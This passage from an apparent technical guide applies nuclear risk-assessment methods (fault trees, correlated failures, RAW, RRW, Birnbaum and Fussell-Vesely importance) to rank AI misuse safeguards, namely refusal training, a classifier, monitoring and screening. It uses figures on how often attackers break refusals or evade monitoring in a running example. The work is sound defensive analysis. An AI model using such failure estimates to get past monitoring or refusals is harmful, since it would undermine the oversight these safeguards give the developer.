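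These reductions depend on each safeguard's own failure probability staying the same. Redesigning safeguards to be more alike may change those probabilities, so the reductions don't imply that a developer should do so.

### How seismic analysts treat correlated failures

An earthquake shakes every component in a plant at once, so seismic analysts can't ignore dependence between failures. *MCS Based Quantification Approach for Seismic PRA Considering Seismic Correlation* (Nakano, Kariya and Ohtori, 2026) reports that analysts usually assume redundant components always fail together and all other components fail independently. Redundant components then share one basic event in the fault tree. The true correlation is probably between these two extremes.

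Nakano and colleagues tested this practice on a model of a hypothetical reactor with about 500 structures and components. At 0.52 g of shaking, the probability of core damage was 0.00112 under every assumption, because random faults and human errors caused most of the damage. At 1.46 g, the probability was 0.167 if all failures were independent and 0.218 if redundant components always failed together.

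Above about 1.3 g, the lowest result came from partial correlation among all components, including those that don't back each other up. It was lower than with complete independence for the same reason that the probability of the top event falls when the classifier and monitoring share a cause. The usual practice includes the correlations that raise risk but omits many that lower it, so it can distort comparisons between safeguards, as other overestimates do.

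Nakano and colleagues model partial correlation with a simulation in which the random numbers for different components tend to be high or low together. Each component still fails at its original rate. The common alternative is the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. They prefer the simulation because analysts would have to set the beta factor for hundreds of combinations.

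Their formula for calculating a beta factor from a joint failure probability also adds the probabilities of shared and separate failures, so it shouldn't be used for unreliable safeguards. For two independent safeguards that each fail with a probability of 0.60, it gives a beta factor of 0.33 instead of 0.

Dependence also affects how analysts should respond to a failure. When the NRC assesses a deficiency that could have affected a component's redundant partners, it adjusts the probability that the components fail together. An AI developer can do the same after an incident. In the running example, if the classifier and monitoring share the cause, learning that the classifier has failed raises the probability that monitoring has also failed from 0.60 to 0.86.

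## Rank safeguards when risk achievement worth stops discriminating

A developer who knows that attackers succeed in 72.8% of campaigns will next want to know which safeguard to work on. Importance measures should help, but in the running example, with independent failures again, they give different answers:

| Safeguard | q | Harm if it always fails | Harm if it never fails | RAW | RRW | Birnbaum |
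|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training (R) | 0.95 | 0.760 | 0.120 | 1.04 | 6.07 | 0.64 |
| Classifier (C) | 0.40 | 0.965 | 0.570 | 1.33 | 1.28 | 0.395 |
| Monitoring (M) | 0.60 | 0.956 | 0.386 | 1.31 | 1.89 | 0.57 |
| Screening (S) | 0.30 | 0.742 | 0.722 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.02 |

Refusal training ranks first by RRW and Birnbaum importance but third by RAW, barely ahead of screening. An analyst who looked only at RAW would conclude that refusal training hardly matters, although perfecting it would cut the probability of harm from 0.728 to 0.12.

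All these values are exact, so approximation error can't explain the disagreement. RAW has two upper limits, and both are low when safeguards are weak.

### Why RAW stays low

Splitting the tree on safeguard i, as in a BDD, gives the top-event probability, P:

P = q × P(i fails) + (1 − q) × P(i works)

Birnbaum importance, B, is the difference between P(i fails) and P(i works). Rearranging gives P(i fails) = P + (1 − q) × B, and dividing by P gives

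RAW = 1 + (1 − q) × B / P

FV, the share of the risk that a perfect safeguard would remove, equals q × B / P. Replacing B / P with FV / q therefore gives

RAW = 1 + FV × (1 − q) / q

For refusal training, FV is 0.835 and (1 − q) / q is 0.053, so RAW = 1 + FV × (1 − q) / q = 1.04. Laitonen and Niemelä derive the same identity for nuclear models in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*. Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta (2018) derive an equivalent one linking RAW to RRW in *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications*. They note that it follows from probability theory alone, so a better algorithm can't remove the limits.

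FV can't exceed 1, so RAW can't exceed 1 + (1 − q) / q, or 1/q. This limit is 1.05 for refusal training, 1.67 for monitoring, 2.50 for the classifier and 3.33 for screening. RAW also can't exceed 1/P, which is 1.37 for all four. Refusal training has a RAW of 1.04, just below its limit of 1.05. As Vrbanić and colleagues put it, unreliable components "cannot have huge RAW", because the present risk already includes their failures.

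Nuclear guidance from NEI, a US industry body, marks a component as potentially significant if its RAW exceeds 2 or its FV exceeds 0.005. A safeguard's RAW cannot exceed 2 if the safeguard fails more than half the time, or if the top event has a probability above one half. None of the four safeguards meets the RAW threshold, but all of them meet the FV threshold, even screening, whose FV is 0.008.

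RAW becomes more informative as failures become rarer. The table scales down all four failure probabilities of the running example:

| Failure probabilities | R | C | M | S | Limit 1/P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the running example | 1.04 | 1.33 | 1.31 | 1.02 | 1.37 |
| Divided by 2 | 1.96 | 2.46 | 2.18 | 1.40 | 4.45 |
| Divided by 10 | 9.4 | 11.8 | 9.3 | 4.4 | 97 |
| Divided by 100 | 94 | 117 | 89 | 38 | 9,376 |

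With probabilities ten times smaller, every safeguard passes the threshold of 2 and refusal training moves up to second place.

Low RAW values also lose information when a program rounds them. The relation that Vrbanić and colleagues derive is

RRW = (1 − q) / (1 − q × RAW)

A reported RAW of 1.04 for refusal training could be rounded from any value between 1.035 and 1.045, so the RRW could be anywhere from 3.0 to 6.9. A reviewer should ask for the probability of harm when the safeguard fails and when it works, and can then calculate all the measures from these.

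### What RAW gets right

Refusal training has a low RAW because it already fails in 95% of campaigns. Losing it entirely would raise the probability of harm only from 0.728 to 0.760.

Birnbaum importance combines this possible loss with the possible gain:

| Safeguard | Risk added if it always fails | Risk removed if it never fails | Birnbaum |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.032 | 0.608 | 0.640 |
| C | 0.237 | 0.158 | 0.395 |
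| M | 0.228 | 0.342 | 0.570 |
| S | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.020 |

If a safeguard always failed, risk would rise by (1 − q) × B, and if it never failed, risk would fall by q × B. Almost all of refusal training's importance comes from the risk that improving it could remove, while a larger share of the classifier's importance comes from the risk that losing it would add.

*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) defined RAW and RRW together, each both as a ratio and as a difference like those in the table. A later article, *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application* (Vesely and Davis, 1985), described their purpose as measuring what a feature is worth "in both controlling and reducing risk". RAW covers the controlling part, so using it alone to decide where to reduce risk leaves out RRW, which matters most for a weak safeguard.

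As a safeguard improves, its importance shifts from RRW to RAW. Multiplying the two gives P(i fails) / P(i works), which doesn't depend on the safeguard's own failure probability. For refusal training the product is always 6.33:

| q for refusal training | Probability of harm | RAW | RRW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.728 | 1.04 | 6.07 |
| 0.80 | 0.632 | 1.20 | 5.27 |
| 0.10 | 0.184 | 4.13 | 1.53 |
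| 0.01 | 0.126 | 6.01 | 1.05 |

A rising RAW may therefore mean that the developer has made the system safer. Vrbanić and colleagues also treat it as a warning that the system has come to rely heavily on one component. In their example, a system's only defence fails with a probability of 0.1 and has a RAW of 10. Halving its failure probability halves the risk but doubles the RAW to 20. Adding a backup that fails half the time instead also halves the risk but leaves the RAW at 10. The two remedies reduce the risk equally, but if something disables the main defence, failure is certain without the backup and has a probability of 0.5 with it.

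A component's RAW can also change when the component itself doesn't. Laitonen and Niemelä describe a system whose pump, valve and pipe must all work. Adding a second pump and valve lowers the system's failure probability from 0.0101 to 0.0000211 and raises the RAW of the shared pipe from 99 to 47,400. The pipe's failure probability hasn't changed, and its failure still disables the whole system, so its Birnbaum importance stays at 1. Laitonen and Niemelä therefore prefer to compare designs using Birnbaum importance together with the failure probability. These vary independently, whereas RAW and FV both depend on the total risk.

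### Errors from adding cut sets

If the analyst calculates importance from the sum of the cut sets, the results can be wrong as well as hard to interpret. These are the Birnbaum values from three methods:

| Safeguard | Exact | Min cut upper bound | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.64 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.395 | 0.41 | 1.25 |
| M | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| S | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.40 |

The classifier's value of 1.25 is impossible, because the difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. The sum also moves the classifier from third place to first and overstates screening's importance twentyfold. The min cut upper bound gives the right order but still overstates screening's importance about fivefold.

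Screening is an example of how the error arises. When screening goes from never failing to always failing, the probability of the cut set {S, C} rises from 0 to 0.40, and the sum counts the whole rise as extra risk. But as before, the customised model is the attacker's only open route in just 5% of those cases, so the true effect is 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02.

Adding the cut sets ranks the safeguards as if their failures were rare, so the summed ranking would be right for a much safer system. If all four failure probabilities were a hundred times smaller, the exact Birnbaum values would be about 0.0100 for refusal training, 0.0124 for the classifier, 0.0095 for monitoring and 0.0040 for screening. These values rank the safeguards in the same order as the last column of the table.

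RAW also depends on how the program makes an event certain. The program can set the event's probability to 1 and leave the list of cut sets unchanged. For refusal training, the cut set probabilities then add up to 0.40 + 0.60 + 0.12 = 1.12. The program can also mark the event as true and reduce the list again. The cut sets become {C}, {M} and {S, C}, but {S, C} is redundant because a classifier failure is now enough by itself, so the total falls to 1.00.

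In a tutorial for PRA analysts, Weglian (2026), in *Cut Set Analysis*, recommends removing the redundant cut sets to get a more accurate answer. Borgonovo (2006), in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, notes that standard PRA software usually takes the shortcut of changing only the probability. Neither method works well with the sum in the running example:

| Safeguard | Exact RAW | Sum, list unchanged | Sum, list reduced again |
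|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1.04 | 1.05 | 0.93 |
| C | 1.33 | 1.70 | 1.17 |
| M | 1.31 | 1.36 | 1.00 |
| S | 1.02 | 1.26 | 0.91 |

After the reduction, losing refusal training or screening appears to make the system safer, because the reduction makes the numerator of RAW more accurate but leaves the denominator at the inflated total of 1.07. In a coherent tree RAW can't fall below 1, so a lower value indicates a calculation error. A BDD avoids this problem and, with independent events, gives 0.760 for refusal training whichever way the analyst makes the failure certain.

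A plausible RAW doesn't show that the other measures are right. For the system that fails when three of six components fail, the summed total is 26% too high, but the summed RAW is only 7% too high (5.5 instead of 5.14), because RAW divides one inflated number by another and much of the excess cancels. RAW is therefore more accurate than the total here, although Nusbaumer writes that importance factors such as RAW are even more questionable than the total for this system. Birnbaum importance is a difference, so the excess doesn't cancel in the same way, and its summed value of 0.100 is 37% above the exact 0.073. Cancellation like that in RAW may help explain why Epstein and Rauzy found smaller errors in the ranking of components than in the frequencies of accident sequences.

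### Four meanings of Fussell-Vesely importance

FV seems a natural alternative to RAW, but analysts use the name for at least four quantities:

- **Failed, given harm.** This is the probability that the safeguard failed, given that the attacker succeeded. Borgonovo and Smith (2025), in *Importance Measures from Complex Reliability Simulations*, use this definition.
- **Cut set occurred.** This is the probability that at least one cut set containing the safeguard occurred, given that the attacker succeeded. Borgonovo's earlier paper uses it, as do Haugen and Rausand, and it also appears in current software such as Wolfram's *FussellVeselyImportance*.
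- **Summed share.** The analyst adds the probabilities of the cut sets that contain the safeguard and divides by the sum of all the cut sets.
- **Share removed.** This is the share of the risk that would disappear if the safeguard never failed, which is the meaning of FV in the RAW formula above.

If the failure probabilities in the running example were a hundred times smaller, all four definitions would give 0.11 for screening. With the actual values, they give very different results:

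| Safeguard | Failed, given harm | Cut set occurred | Summed share | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| M | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| S | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.008 |

The values for screening differ by a factor of 37. Screening fails in 31% of harmful campaigns and 30% of all campaigns, so its failure is almost unrelated to the harm. The probability in the first column is q × RAW, so when RAW is close to 1, it is close to q, the failure probability. A safeguard that protected no route and failed 90% of the time would score 0.90 in that column, well above monitoring and the classifier.

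The "cut set occurred" definition leaves out campaigns in which screening failed but the customised model was still closed to the attacker. But it includes campaigns in which the attacker also had another open route. Perfect screening would prevent only the 0.8% of harmful campaigns in which the customised model was the only open route.

Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024), in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches*, make this argument with a system that fails if any two of its three components fail. If each component fails half the time, a cut set containing component A has occurred in 75% of system failures. Perfecting A would remove only 50% of the failures, because when all three components fail, the other two are enough to cause the system failure. The 75%, even when calculated exactly, therefore doesn't measure what improving A would achieve.

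Bäckström and colleagues therefore recommend using the share removed, which they call fractional contribution. Their company plans to display it in RiskSpectrum as "FC/FV" and to relabel the old measure "FVH", where H stands for "historical". They would keep the old measure for quick approximations and comparisons with earlier results.

The choice of definition can also change the ranking, although all four columns above give the same order. Suppose refusal training failed half the time and the classifier failed 95% of the time. A cut set containing the classifier would have occurred in 98% of harmful campaigns, compared with 77% for refusal training. But perfecting refusal training would remove 55% of the risk, slightly more than the 53% for the classifier. Borgonovo writes that the two definitions always rank components identically in PRA models. That is true if the analyst adds the cut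 set probabilities, because both definitions then reduce to the summed share.

A reviewer should ask for the formula as well as the name of an importance measure, because a description may not match its formula. Weglian's slides give the formula for the share removed but describe it as the fraction of risk that includes a particular failure, which fits the cut-set definition better. They also describe Birnbaum importance as a slope but write it as the ratio P(i fails) / P(i works). For refusal training, the ratio is 6.33 and the slope is 0.64.

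### Choose the measure that fits the decision

For a small tree, the best method is to recalculate the risk for each option. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) gave similar advice in a letter, *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000). It wrote that decisions are best based on each option's effect on the risk itself, and that importance measures help when this effect is hard to calculate. It called the measures' definitions "somewhat arbitrary" and said nobody knew how the usual thresholds related to the risk of an accident.

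Importance measures are still a convenient way to summarise the options. *An overview of PSA importance measures* (van der Borst and Schoonakker, 2001) shows that two measures are enough to describe how risk depends on a component. Nuclear analysts most often use RAW and FV, but other pairs are better for weak safeguards.

**Improvements can be compared by multiplying a safeguard's Birnbaum importance by the reduction in its failure probability, q.** The product is the reduction in risk, and it is exact for a change of any size to one safeguard. Refusal training has a Birnbaum importance of 0.64, so cutting its failure probability from 0.95 to 0.80 lowers the probability of harm by 0.64 × 0.15 = 0.096. The same cut of 0.15 would lower it by 0.086 for monitoring, 0.059 for the classifier and 0.003 for screening.

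Equal cuts in failure probability may not be equally hard to achieve. Over a campaign of 50 attempts, lowering refusal training's failure probability to 0.80 requires reducing the break rate per attempt from 5.8% to 3.2%, while lowering monitoring's to 0.45 requires raising the detection rate per attempt from 1.0% to 1.6%. Borgonovo shows that ranking by Birnbaum importance amounts to assuming the same absolute change in every failure probability, while ranking by the share removed amounts to assuming the same proportional change. The analyst needs neither assumption if engineers can estimate how far a given budget would lower each probability. If that budget could lower refusal training's to 0.90 or monitoring's to 0.50, risk would fall by 0.032 or 0.057 respectively, so monitoring would be the better investment despite its lower Birnbaum importance.

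The analyst should recalculate the ranking after each improvement, because a safeguard's Birnbaum importance depends on the other safeguards. For screening, it is 0.40 × (1 − q), where q is the probability that refusal training fails. Its value is 0.02 at present, but it would rise to 0.08 if q fell to 80% and to 0.20 if q fell to 50%. If q fell below 40%, screening would matter more than monitoring, because better refusals close the attacker's other routes and leave the customised model as the main weakness.

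The analyst also can't add the gains from separate improvements. Lowering the failure probability of refusal training to 0.80 and that of monitoring to 0.45 together reduces the risk by 0.168, while the separate gains sum to 0.182.

**A developer can use RRW to find the most that improving one safeguard could achieve.** Refusal training has an RRW of 6.07, so work on refusals alone cannot bring the probability of harm below 0.728 / 6.07 = 0.12. A developer with a target of 0.05 would have to improve something else as well. The corresponding minimum is 0.386 for monitoring, 0.57 for the classifier and 0.722 for screening.

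RRW differs most from RAW when every route depends on the same weak safeguard. If the developer withdraws the customised model, both remaining routes require refusal training to fail. Perfect refusals would then eliminate the modelled risk, so the RRW is infinite, while the RAW is still only 1.05.

**RAW can help developers decide which working safeguards to preserve.** It is most useful for planning maintenance and deciding how urgently to repair a fault. If the developer switches the classifier off for an update, the probability of harm from a campaign during that time rises from 0.728 to 0.965. If customer screening is down instead, it rises only to 0.742. The classifier is therefore a higher priority for a backup or a quick repair, even though screening fails less often. Reporting the new probability beside the RAW shows how close the RAW is to its limit of 1/P.

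When safeguards share a cause of failure, an analysis must specify which failures an improvement prevents. Suppose, as before, that a cause with a probability of 0.30 defeats both refusal training and the classifier, for a total risk of 0.729. If the developer eliminates only the separate failures of refusal training, the risk falls to 0.33, an RRW of 2.2. If the improved refusals also withstand the shared cause, the risk falls to 0.12, an RRW of 6.1. According to Bäckström and colleagues, RiskSpectrum calculates RRW for the separate failure alone, so its output would correspond to the RRW of 2.2.

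An analyst can estimate all these measures from one set of simulated campaigns. Borgonovo and Smith do this by comparing the runs in which a component failed with those in which it worked, which avoids a new simulation for every component. A very unreliable safeguard works in few runs, which makes the estimate of its RRW less precise. Refusal training holds in only about 500 of 10,000 simulated campaigns, so its estimated RRW has a standard error of roughly 12%. A separate simulation of 10,000 campaigns in which refusals always hold would reduce this to about 3%.

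Borgonovo and Smith's formula for estimating FV is also worth checking before copying it into code, because it doesn't match their own definition. The formula divides the number of runs in which both the component and the system fail by the number in which the component fails, but the definition requires dividing by the number in which the system fails. For refusal training, the printed formula would give 0.76 instead of 0.99.
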